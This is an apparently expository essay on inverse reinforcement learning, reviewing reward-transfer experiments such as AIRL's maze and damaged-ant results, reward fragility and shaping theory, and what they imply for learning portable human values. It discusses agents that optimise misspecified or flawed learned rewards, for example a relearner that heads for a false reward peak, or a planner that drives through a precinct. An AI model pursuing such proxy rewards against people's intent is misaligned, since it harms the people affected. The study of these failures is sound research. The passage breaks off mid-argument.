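# Reward transfer in simulated control and the prospects for learning portable human values

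## Rewards, policies and the hope for portable values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. They usually produce a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and an engineer can then train a new agent to earn the highest total score it can. Roboticists use these methods to teach machines from human demonstrations. Transport researchers use them to model how people choose routes, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that work, mentions industrial systems that run on road maps with hundreds of millions of states.

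Some people who work on AI safety have hoped that a machine could infer human values from human behaviour, and that the inferred values would stay valid as the world changed. A powerful AI system could then act on them in circumstances that no human demonstrator had ever met. The hope is appealing partly because of experiments in simulated mazes and robot bodies, where an inferred reward sometimes still produced correct behaviour after a change that made a copied policy fail. It is far from obvious how much these experiments can show about human values.

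### States, actions and scores

Take a woman who drives to work every morning. At each moment she is in some *state*, which consists of the position of her car, the time and the traffic around her. She picks an *action*, such as turning right. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next, and they include the road layout, the speed limits and the timing of the lights. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her action in each state, such as turning right at the bakery or leaving the motorway at the third exit. Her *reward function* scores the states she passes through. Suppose for now that she cares only about a short trip. Then a reward of minus one for every minute on the road describes her aim completely.

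What counts is the total over the whole journey. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that makes

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

as large as possible. Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, E is an average over chance events such as traffic, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The dynamics are no part of R. They come in through the average, because they settle which states follow from which actions. The best policy therefore depends on the reward and the dynamics together.

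If the motorway takes 20 minutes and the river road 30, they score −20 and −30, and she takes the motorway. If roadworks then lengthen the motorway trip to 45 minutes, her reward function stays the same, but her best policy is now to take the river road.

A machine could learn from her driving by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a policy to copy her action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), presents this as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects pairs of states and actions, chooses a model and a measure of error, and adjusts the model until its predicted actions match the recorded ones, without using a reward. The method is simple and often effective, but small errors can compound even when the environment stays the same. They carry the learner into states that the demonstrator never visited, where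 it has no examples to copy and so makes more errors. Engineers can correct much of this by having the demonstrator supply the right actions for the new states, provided that the demonstrator is still available and knows what to do there.

IRL first infers the reward, then trains a policy on it. Gammelli and colleagues describe most algorithms as a loop that adjusts the reward function to explain the demonstrations better, then adjusts a policy to maximise the current reward, and repeats until both converge. Often the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measured properties of a situation such as the speed limit or the number of stop signs, and the algorithm only has to find the weights. It also needs a *behaviour model*, an assumed link between what the demonstrator wants and what she does. The simplest model assumes she acts optimally. A softer and very common one assumes she is more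 likely to take an action the more reward it leads to.

The textbook illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from some expert routes. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular junction, and it can fail at junctions the expert never crossed. An IRL method might instead find that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street.

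### Why a goal might outlast the route

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) derived three early IRL algorithms. They also wrote that the reward function, not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's introduction to IRL, *Learning from humans*. The field has repeated this claim ever since.

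The commuter example makes the claim plausible. Her reward fits on one line, while her policy needs an entry for every junction she might reach. More importantly, the policy combines what she wants with how the roads ran when she was observed, whereas the reward contains only what she wants, if the inference has gone well. When the roads change, a planner with a new map can work out a new route from the old reward but very little from a list of turns.

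Recent papers still motivate their work this way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) presents a compact, transferable representation of an agent's preferences as the main strength of learning rewards. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that imitation can do well in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, but calls IRL "crucial" when the target environment follows different rules. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a small demonstration that a cloned policy, moved unchanged into a new environment, can produce behaviour with no sensible purpose.

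The condition "if the inference has gone well" matters, though, because a reward function is not always portable. A rule that gives one point for turning right at the bakery and another for leaving at the third exit is a reward function, but it contains nothing except the route. This problem also arises in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a copied policy a "less portable" representation than a reward, yet they also report inferred rewards that merely encouraged mimicry of the expert and failed once the environment changed. Ng and Russell had already identified the underlying difficulty, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy equally good.

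Only some reward functions are portable. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim only that a reward can transfer "in principle". For human travellers, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes transfer depend on whether the learned reward captures a stable preference. A reward that instead captures one city's congestion, or the habits of one platform's users, will not carry over.

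### From commuters to human values

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Writing the goal by hand has often failed. Anca Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a robot told to clean up a room that contains a carefully built house of cards. The instruction "clean up" doesn't specify that the cards should be left standing. In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she describes how worries like this led researchers to learn reward functions from people instead of writing them.

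Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described the resulting hope in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). An AI system would observe what humans do and say, work out what they care about, and use the answer as its utility function. A utility function plays the same part here as a reward function, and may score whole histories. Shah had already come to doubt this idea, but others have proposed parts of it with more conviction and different safeguards.

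Russell presents his version in his book *Human Compatible*. Rohin Shah's newsletter summary quotes the book's three principles for a beneficial machine: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The last principle is IRL on the scale of humanity. Russell considers the uncertainty just as important, because a machine that is unsure of its objective has reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. The three principles don't require anyone to infer human preferences once and then stop.

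A bolder proposal is *ambitious value learning*. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function must capture what humans care about well enough that the system can do better than humans could by human standards. Much work on IRL instead uses the inferred reward to imitate the demonstrator, and so can at best match the demonstrator's performance. In the comments, Shah said he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong target.

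Shah's definition assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including whatever one could learn by placing a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and watching what they do. This assumption allows him to ignore some practical problems, including *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which someone uses it. If an observer can sample every possible situation, no situation is new. (The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that people given different experiences would end up with different values, so even sampling every situation might not be enough.) But ambitious value learning, so defined, lends no support to the hope that inferred values are portable, because it sets aside the difficulty that portability would have to overcome. Real observers still face that difficulty, since they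 have only a finite record of human behaviour from a short stretch of history.

*Reward modelling* is closer to engineering practice. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback, which may be demonstrations, scores or comparisons, and training a policy on the result. They describe this as separating "what to achieve" from "how to achieve it", the same idea as Ng and Russell's. Their approach depends on two stated assumptions: that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

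Leike and colleagues also offer a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. If there are any histories in which the agent behaves as it should, a function that rewards only those histories will do. The proof is sound but has little practical use, since nobody knows how to specify the set of such histories. They also need the right data and a reward model that "generalizes correctly", and they acknowledge that success is not guaranteed.

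### The argument in five premises

Nobody quoted so far makes the argument from transfer experiments to human values in one place. The version below is a reconstruction of what a person would have to believe to make it.

1. Inferred rewards have survived changes of environment that defeated copied policies.
2. Human values are enough like the rewards in those experiments.
3. People demonstrate their values well enough for a learner to infer them.
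4. The changes to come resemble the changes in the experiments.
5. The values themselves hold still while the world changes.

Therefore, values inferred from human behaviour will be portable: they will still recommend what people would want after the world has changed.

Only the first premise reports a result, which Fu and colleagues obtained with a simulated maze and a simulated ant-like robot. The next three assert similarities that are meant to extend that result to people. Because similarity comes in degrees, the argument can be weak even if no premise is flatly false. If a premise does fail, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, since inferred values might be portable for another reason.

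The commuter meets all five conditions because the example was built that way. Her aim is a simple score over states, she drives competently, and the roadworks change how long a road takes while leaving the car, the office and the meaning of a minute unchanged. Human values might be hard to write as such a score, and people, unlike the commuter, procrastinate and plan badly. The changes that worry Shah are also much stranger than roadworks. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines a future in which people exist as software and can easily copy themselves. The principle of one vote per person, which seems settled today, would then let somebody decide every election by making millions of copies of themselves.

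The fifth premise differs in kind from the other four because, if it is false, improving the inference does not help. Suppose that after a year on the river road the commuter has come to love the view and would now gladly spend ten extra minutes on it. An observer who inferred last year's reward perfectly would still plan the wrong trip, because the commuter's preferences have changed. The summary of *Human Compatible* notes that preferences often change over time and leaves open whether a machine should serve the ones people have now when it can predict that they will change.

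Mistakes about the demonstrator or her aims can stay hidden until the environment changes. Before the roadworks, "she wants a short trip" and "she likes motorways" predict the same turns every morning, so no amount of data from those mornings can distinguish them. They first predict different turns on the day the roadworks begin, when somebody is already relying on the inferred reward. Good performance in the old environment is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is the right one to use in a new environment.

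### Two strengths of the conclusion

Calling inferred rewards "portable" can mean that they transfer better than copied behaviour (the *comparative conclusion*) or, more strongly, that they transfer well enough for a powerful system to optimise (the *absolute conclusion*). Evidence for the comparative conclusion is easy to mistake for evidence for the absolute one.

A measure that Villin and colleagues use makes the difference exact. Let P be the new dynamics, and let V(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect to collect under P. (Their own definition adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes no difference here.) Train a policy on the inferred reward under P and call it π̂. The loss from relying on the inferred reward is then

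best achievable V − V(π̂),

and Villin and colleagues ask for a reward that keeps this loss small in the worst case across a whole set of dynamics. The absolute conclusion is a claim of that form, with the set widened to include the changes that the real world will bring. The comparative conclusion says only that V(π̂) is larger than V(clone), the total for the copied policy. If the best policy could earn 100 after some change, the clone earns 10 and the policy trained on the inferred reward earns 40, the comparative conclusion holds comfortably and the loss is still 60.

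Every quantity in the formula refers to the true reward. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote that reward and can compute the loss as precisely as needed. For human values, nobody has direct access to the true reward. A trial could still show that people prefer one system's behavior to another's, which bears on the comparative conclusion, but there is no equally direct way to measure how far the better system falls short of the best possible one.

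The two conclusions can even be opposites. Suppose the commuter cares about pedestrians as well as minutes, but bollards have always kept cars out of the shopping precinct, so her driving never revealed this and the inferred reward counts only minutes. If the city removes the bollards, the clone still sits in the roadworks for 45 minutes, while the planner with the inferred reward finds the new short cut and drives straight through the precinct. The copied behaviour transfers better here because the clone is bad at finding new ways to score well.

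Dragan describes the same pattern as a route to serious harm. Developers infer a goal that is not quite what people want, deploy an agent that optimises it very well, and the agent changes the world in ways nobody wanted. In October 2024, she thought this was already happening in a mild form. The learned rewards were imperfect, but systems could not do anything very consequential with them and did not optimise them well in new situations. She argued that the big risks would come when models could pursue goals coherently after circumstances had changed. On this account, a reward function with a fixed error may be adequate for a weak system but dangerous for a strong one, so the absolute conclusion has to meet a higher standard when a more capable system uses it.

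Shah's doubts concern the absolute conclusion too. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that once the world has changed a great deal, an inferred value function will be "weirdly wrong" in ways that no one can predict. He regarded it as settled that nobody should infer a utility function by IRL and then optimise it forever. He was more hopeful about systems that use an inferred reward as a guide for the present, hold it for a limited time and keep checking with people. These views are compatible with the comparative conclusion, since an inferred reward may well be a better guide to new conditions than a policy learned in old ones.

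## Reward transfer in mazes and simulated robots

The first premise depends mostly on experiments that Fu and colleagues published in 2017, using a method they call adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Every transfer experiment had the same outline. They wrote a true reward, trained a policy on it by trial and error, and recorded that policy's behaviour as the demonstrations, so the demonstrator was a program, not a person. AIRL then inferred a reward from the demonstrations, without access to the true reward. Finally, they changed the environment, trained a new policy there on the inferred reward, and scored its behaviour with the true reward.

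### How AIRL infers a reward

AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a classifier. The classifier receives a single step of behaviour, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and estimates whether the step came from the demonstrator or the policy. The policy then learns to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The classifier trains again on the policy's new behaviour, and the cycle continues until the policy's behaviour looks like the demonstrator's.

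Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an older method, uses the same contest but produces only a policy. Once its training has fully succeeded, its classifier can do no better than answer "50 per cent" for every step, and an agent can't learn anything from a score that never varies. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by building a reward into the classifier. AIRL first gives each step the score

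f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, and then estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as

exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and g is the inferred reward. The function h is meant to absorb how promising each state was in the old environment. That information would mislead an agent in a new environment, so the new policy trains on g alone.

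Fu and colleagues tested two versions of g, one that depends only on the state and one that can also depend on the action. A state-only reward is less able to encode the demonstrator's route because it cannot reward a particular action, such as turning left.

### A random problem, a maze and an ant

The smallest test had 16 states and four actions, with randomly drawn probabilities of moving from one state to another. The true reward was one point for any action taken in state 0, and the agent always started in state 1. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy. The state-action version produced a shaped reward, which leads to the right policy under the old dynamics but may lead to a different policy under new ones. Fu and colleagues then ran a transfer test on these small problems. They conclude that across all their transfer tests, the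 state-only rewards still produced "optimal or near-optimal behavior", while methods that ignore shaping failed.

That phrase can be checked against the maze and ant tasks. Fu, Luo and Levine explain on the project's website that in both tasks the reward function stayed the same and only the dynamics changed. In the maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. During the demonstrations the gap was on the left, so the point learned to pass there. For the test, the experimenters moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right.

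The ant is a simulated four-legged robot whose task is to run forward. Before the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact ant ran sideways, but the damaged one could not. To make progress, it had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations.

The table gives the mean true reward over five runs after the change. Higher is better, including for the negative maze scores. GAN-GCL is another IRL method, whose classifier evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps.

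| Policy tested after the change | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied from the demonstrator by GAIL, then moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

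In the maze, the state-only reward closed 98% of the difference in performance between the copied policy and the policy trained on the true reward, so "near-optimal" is a fair description. The copied policy kept heading for the old opening. The policies trained on state-action rewards did too, because those rewards had encoded the path rather than the destination.

Under the usual ant reward, as described in the documentation of the Gym Library, a collection of standard simulated tasks, the ant gains points for forward speed, loses points for large actions and hard contacts, and collects a fixed bonus for every time step in which it stays healthy. An ant that lay still would therefore score roughly zero, or more than zero with the bonus. A negative score means that the ant would have done about as well or better by not moving. This fits the paper's remark that every alternative to state-only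 AIRL failed "to move forward at all".

Against that baseline, 130.3 is a success, since the damaged ant did learn to crawl forward. But it is only 41% of the 315.5 that a policy trained on the true reward achieved with the same damaged body, so the result is not "near-optimal". Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), who later reused the code for *f-IRL*, note that this ant differs slightly from the standard one. If it kept the health bonus, some of the 130.3 came from staying healthy, and the ant achieved less than 41% of the possible progress. In terms of the two conclusions set out earlier, the ant is good evidence that a reward can transfer better than copied behaviour, but it still scored 185 points less than it did with the policy trained on the true reward.

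The comparison favours the inferred rewards in one respect, because a policy trained on an inferred reward could practise in the new maze or with the damaged body, while the copied policy had no chance to adjust. Practice alone could therefore explain some of the inferred reward's advantage. The other inferred rewards serve as a control, since policies trained on them had the same chance to practise and still failed. In the maze, all three did slightly or much worse than the copied policy. The advantage therefore depended on the particular reward that state-only AIRL had found.

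### The cost of leaving actions out

Fu and colleagues found no general advantage for inferring a reward when policies were tested in the same environment as the demonstrations. They gave each method 50 demonstrations of four standard tasks. AIRL used its state-action reward because transfer was not the aim. GAIL scored 1358.7 and AIRL 1238.6 on the intact ant, and 140.2 and 139.1 on a swimming robot. AIRL did better on half-cheetah, a simulated robot that runs in two dimensions, scoring 1839.8 against GAIL's 1642.8. They considered the overall difference negligible.

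The state-only version of AIRL, the one that transfers, did worse on some of these tasks than the version whose reward could depend on actions. It scored 891.9 against 1839.8 on half-cheetah and 1089.3 against 1238.6 on the ant, but did almost as well on the swimmer. A plausible reason for the half-cheetah gap is that the true reward there penalizes large actions, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot do. An engineer using AIRL therefore has to choose between a reward that fits the demonstrations well and one that is more likely to work in other environments.

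Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an even larger drop in performance with state-only rewards. In their half-cheetah runs, AIRL scored 1826.26 with a state-action reward and 121.10 with a state-only reward, while the demonstrator scored 2139.83. They point out that most practical applications need action penalties because large motor forces are undesirable or even dangerous. A method that cannot learn such penalties may be unsuitable for a real robot even if it transfers well in a maze.

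### Later tests of the same tasks

Qureshi and colleagues also reran AIRL on the moved wall and the damaged ant. On the ant, state-only AIRL scored 175.51, which is 41% of the 432.66 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. The original experiment found the same ratio, but its policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Both policies were trained with the same algorithm on what should be nearly the same task, so neither score is a firm ceiling on what the damaged ant could do.

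The EAIRL paper attributes the shortfall to the missing action penalty. An ant trained on the state-only reward moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. EAIRL, the paper's own method, lets the reward depend on actions and tries to prevent overfitting by encouraging the policy to seek *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This is meant to keep the policy from settling too early into narrowly imitating the demonstrator. A policy trained on EAIRL's reward scored 348.43 on the damaged ant, which is 81% of the score for the true reward. In the maze it scored −7.01, compared with −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −4.98 for the true reward.

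AIRL's state-action reward scored −41.4 on the damaged ant in Fu and colleagues' original study but 46.12 in Qureshi and colleagues' rerun. It was still by far the worst reward in the rerun, though the ant apparently made some progress with it. Qureshi and colleagues did not run the transfer tests on a copied policy, so their results show how well the rewards transferred but not whether copying would have done worse.

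Ni and colleagues got much worse results with AIRL. Their own method, f-IRL, searches for a state-only reward that makes an agent visit the same states as the demonstrator, in the same proportions. When they ran AIRL on the damaged ant for comparison, they "couldn't match" the published performance, so they reprinted the original score of 130.3 beside their own scores of 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL, a much older method. On standard tasks without transfer, their AIRL policies earned at most 19% of the demonstrator's score, even after heavy tuning. They had replaced the original training algorithm with a newer one, which may partly explain the poor results.

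Their comparison has two weaknesses. It lists −29.9 as the copied policy's score on the ant, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze; the ant score was −58.8. It also gives 315.5 for the true reward, the same number as in the original study, which used the older algorithm. If the newer algorithm would have earned more from the true reward, f-IRL's 141.1 is less than the apparent 45% of the achievable score. Ni and colleagues reached 232.5 with more demonstrations, but that figure is the best of several runs, so it isn't comparable with the averages.

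Other implementations of AIRL have worked well on some tasks. The open-source library imitation has published scores for ten runs of AIRL per task, again without transfer. On the scale used in its *Benchmark Summary*, a random agent scores 0 and the demonstrator 1. AIRL averaged 0.98 on the ant and 0.63 on half-cheetah, where the standard deviation was 0.41. With that much variation, a method can look excellent or poor in a small set of runs, and most of the transfer results come from five runs or fewer.

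Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) designed OPIRL to need less practice than AIRL. AIRL learns from fresh behaviour after each update of the policy, which would be slow on a physical robot, whereas OPIRL stores past behaviour and reuses it. They compared OPIRL with AIRL, f-IRL, behavioural cloning and two newer imitation methods, moving both rewards and policies from one simulated environment to another. OPIRL's rewards generalised best, and the imitation methods failed to generalise. This supports the conclusion that learned rewards transfer better than copied policies, using a wider range of copied policies than Fu and colleagues had tried.

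Some later results also suggest that the state-only restriction can be avoided. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) presents DARL, a method that learns rewards that can depend on actions. DARL compresses each state and action into a form that makes the next state as hard as possible to predict, then passes the result to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives little information about the old dynamics that could end up in the reward. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, DARL's rewards agreed better with the true reward and led to higher scores than those learned by competing adversarial methods.

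More recent scores continue this trend. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 0,2 disabled (Target)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from January 2025 for another version of the damaged ant. The expert scores 3590.57, a method called TraIRL scores 3156.54 (88% of the expert's score), and f-IRL scores 1652.89 (46%). These scores are about ten times as large as those in the older studies, so the tasks must differ in length or scoring, and the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, TraIRL's result suggests that 41% is not the limit of what an inferred reward can achieve on an ant.

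Most of this work changes the dynamics and keeps the task the same. *Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations*, which introduces the method BC-IRL, instead varies the task's start and goal positions. In one of its examples, a point has to reach the centre of a flat space. The paper reports that earlier IRL methods overfitted to the demonstrations and did not learn rewards that generalised to new positions. A reward may therefore still work after a wall is moved but fail when the agent starts somewhere else.

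### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

Luo and colleagues identify a second reason why rewards fail to transfer, unrelated to dynamics. During adversarial training, the classifier is always trained on behaviour from the current policy. As the policy improves, the classifier gets fewer examples of bad behaviour and gradually loses the ability to recognise it. By the end of training, it can tell good behaviour from slightly worse behaviour, but it may give high scores to absurd behaviour from an untrained agent, and every new agent starts untrained.

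Fu and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix, where they write that rewards taken from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch because they fit the most recent behaviour too closely. As a partial remedy, they kept training the classifier on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds. So even the successful transfer results depended on a precaution against failure in the original environment.

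McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures directly. They learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations, which makes their work closer to the reward modelling that Leike and colleagues proposed than to IRL. Their procedure repeats four steps. An agent acts in the environment, a labeller compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, a neural network adjusts its reward function to fit the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. The labeller was a simulation that knew the true reward. It preferred clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

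exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total true rewards of the two clips. It made occasional errors, therefore, but only of the kind that the learning method expected.

Researchers usually evaluate such a method by the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward. McKinney and colleagues call this agent the *sampler*. They also froze the learned reward, trained a new agent on it from random starting values in the same environment, and scored this *relearner* with the true reward. If the learned reward captures the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler, but it often did much worse.

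The clearest results come from half-cheetah. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million time steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but relearners trained on their rewards performed worse, so judging the rewards by the samplers' performance would have ranked them in the wrong order.

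McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this effect comes from the clips used to train the reward network. A sampler with a small training budget stays mediocre for longer, so its clips cover bad, middling and good running. A sampler with a large budget soon becomes good, so nearly all its clips show good running. From those clips, the reward network would learn fine distinctions among good gaits but very little about how to get from flailing to running. The effect did not appear in a simple grid with 100 cells, where longer training left the relearners' performance roughly unchanged.

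A second experiment shows the failure in a setting that is easier to inspect. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns true reward by staying in the inner room. A competent sampler rarely leaves that room, so the comparisons contain little information about the outer one. A neural network still assigns a reward to every outer cell, and sometimes assigns a very high one for no good reason. The sampler may never come across this error, but a relearner that looks for the highest score can find it, move to the outer room and earn almost no true reward.

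Averaging several networks largely solved this problem. McKinney and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and used the mean. The networks gave similar outputs where they had data but made different errors where they had none, so the averaged reward had fewer and lower false peaks. With a single network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers and almost as many did substantially worse. With five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit from the ensemble. McKinney and colleagues caution that fixes that work in small environments may not work in larger ones.

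Some learned rewards are less fragile. When Ni and colleagues ran a similar test in unchanged environments, new agents trained on f-IRL's rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the demonstrator's score on four standard tasks. Agents trained on AIRL's reward for half-cheetah scored slightly below zero on the same test. Both methods learned from demonstrations, and half-cheetah's true reward is a simple sum of speed and effort, so retraining can fail even without comparisons or a complicated goal.

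### How much of the first premise survives

Some inferred rewards have kept working after changes of environment in which copied policies failed. The evidence no longer comes from a single laboratory, since Qureshi and colleagues reran the work and Hoshino and colleagues made further comparisons. But the rewards that transferred came from methods designed for transfer, and most of the rewards that Fu and colleagues tested did not transfer. The successes ranged from almost no loss in the maze to a loss of more than half on the original ant.

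The most troublesome finding for the wider argument is that there was little warning of the failures. AIRL's state-action reward led to better performance than its state-only reward on the intact ant, but failed after the ant was damaged. On half-cheetah, the best samplers came with the worst rewards. In both cases, someone who could observe only the original agents in the original environment would have had reason to choose the wrong reward.

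## When demonstrations fix a reward that works elsewhere

Mathematicians can work out exactly which rewards fit a given behaviour and which of those keep working under new dynamics. This can explain failures like that of AIRL's state-action reward. They have also found conditions under which every reward that fits the demonstrations will transfer, so an engineer can use any of them.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

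Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all of them, provided that the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. *Shaping* causes more trouble. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a journey through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

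−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

In the discounted sum, every added term cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term that discounting shrinks to zero. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. Fu and colleagues note that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

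Since Φ can take any value in each state, an environment with 1,000 states leaves 1,000 numbers that behaviour there cannot settle. Even this assumes a helpful demonstrator. One who always takes the single best action reveals which action is best but not by how much, and that leaves still more rewards in play. Most of the guarantees below therefore assume a noisy expert, who takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

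exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s, and τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the choices are. Such an expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how serious it is. An observer who knew the expert's exact probabilities in one environment could work out the reward up to shaping.

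### Two exits

A one-decision problem is enough to show how shaping causes trouble. An agent starts in state S. Left leads to state G, which is worth 1, and Right leads to state D, which is worth 0. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting.

Let Φ be the best total still available from each state, so that Φ(S) = 1, Φ(G) = 1 and Φ(D) = 0. Shaping the true reward with this Φ gives the two actions in S the scores

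Left: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0
Right: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Each score is the action's *advantage*, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one. These scores explain the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Fu and colleagues show that AIRL converges on scores of this kind when its reward can depend on actions.

Now swap the exits, so that Left leads to D and Right to G.

| Learned reward | Value of Left after the swap | Value of Right after the swap | Choice | True reward earned |
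|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action scores | 0 | −1 | Left | 0 |
| State-only reward (1 in G, 0 elsewhere) | 0 | 1 | Right | 1 |

The action scores have turned into a copied policy, as the state-action rewards did in the maze.

The shaping formula itself is not at fault. It contains s′, the state that actually comes next. Had the learner stored its scores by destination, with 0 for a move from S to G and −1 for a move from S to D, the agent would have chosen Right after the swap. The failure arises because a reward that depends only on the state and the action has no place for s′. The learner has to fill in the old destination, T(s, a), which gives

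r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

Under new dynamics T′, the harmless version would have to use Φ(T′(s, a)) instead. But the score for Left still includes the value of G, even though Left no longer leads there.

### The case for state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* from a set of dynamics if it gives the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove two theorems about such rewards.

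Their first theorem applies when the true reward depends only on the state and the learner considers only state-only rewards. The learned reward must also explain the expert's behaviour, meaning that its action values differ from the true ones by an amount that may vary by state but is the same for every action. The environment must also meet a *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states. If all this holds, the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, so it works under any dynamics.

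The proof is short. If both rewards explain the behaviour, they must satisfy

r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

for every state s′ that can follow s. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so f must have the same value in all the states that the agent could reach from s. The chains of links then spread that value to every state. Once f is constant, the difference between the rewards is constant too.

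This argument works when each action has one definite outcome. When outcomes are random, f(s′) becomes an average over possible next states, and two averages can be equal even if the values behind them differ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes, for a different purpose, an environment where this problem occurs. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Each state can lead to both, so the decomposability condition holds. But because the expert's actions don't affect the next state, it has no reason to prefer any of them, and *every* state-only reward fits its behaviour, including the true reward with its sign reversed. The theorem therefore needs deterministic transitions, or some other guarantee that actions affect the next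 state enough.

Fu and colleagues state their result about AIRL itself more carefully. They prove that in deterministic environments it recovers a state-only reward up to a constant, and that the function h then absorbs all the shaping. AIRL also recovered the reward in their random 16-state problems, where outcomes depended on chance. This is not very surprising, because with four actions in each of 16 states, f has to satisfy 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and randomly drawn probabilities will almost never allow any solution but a constant.

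The second theorem is a converse, which states that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must be state-only. This is too strong for rewards that can depend on the next state, since a shaped reward written in terms of the next state also works under all dynamics. The theorem is correct, however, for rewards that depend on the state and action. Suppose every action in a state leads to the same next state. If the true reward is state-only, the agent should be indifferent between those actions, and a learned reward that favours one of them gives the wrong policy.

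Later researchers found that AIRL often transferred poorly, and some blamed the decomposability condition for being unrealistic. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the method using the theory of large random matrices. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while the expert is acting. If I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states, their condition is

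rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

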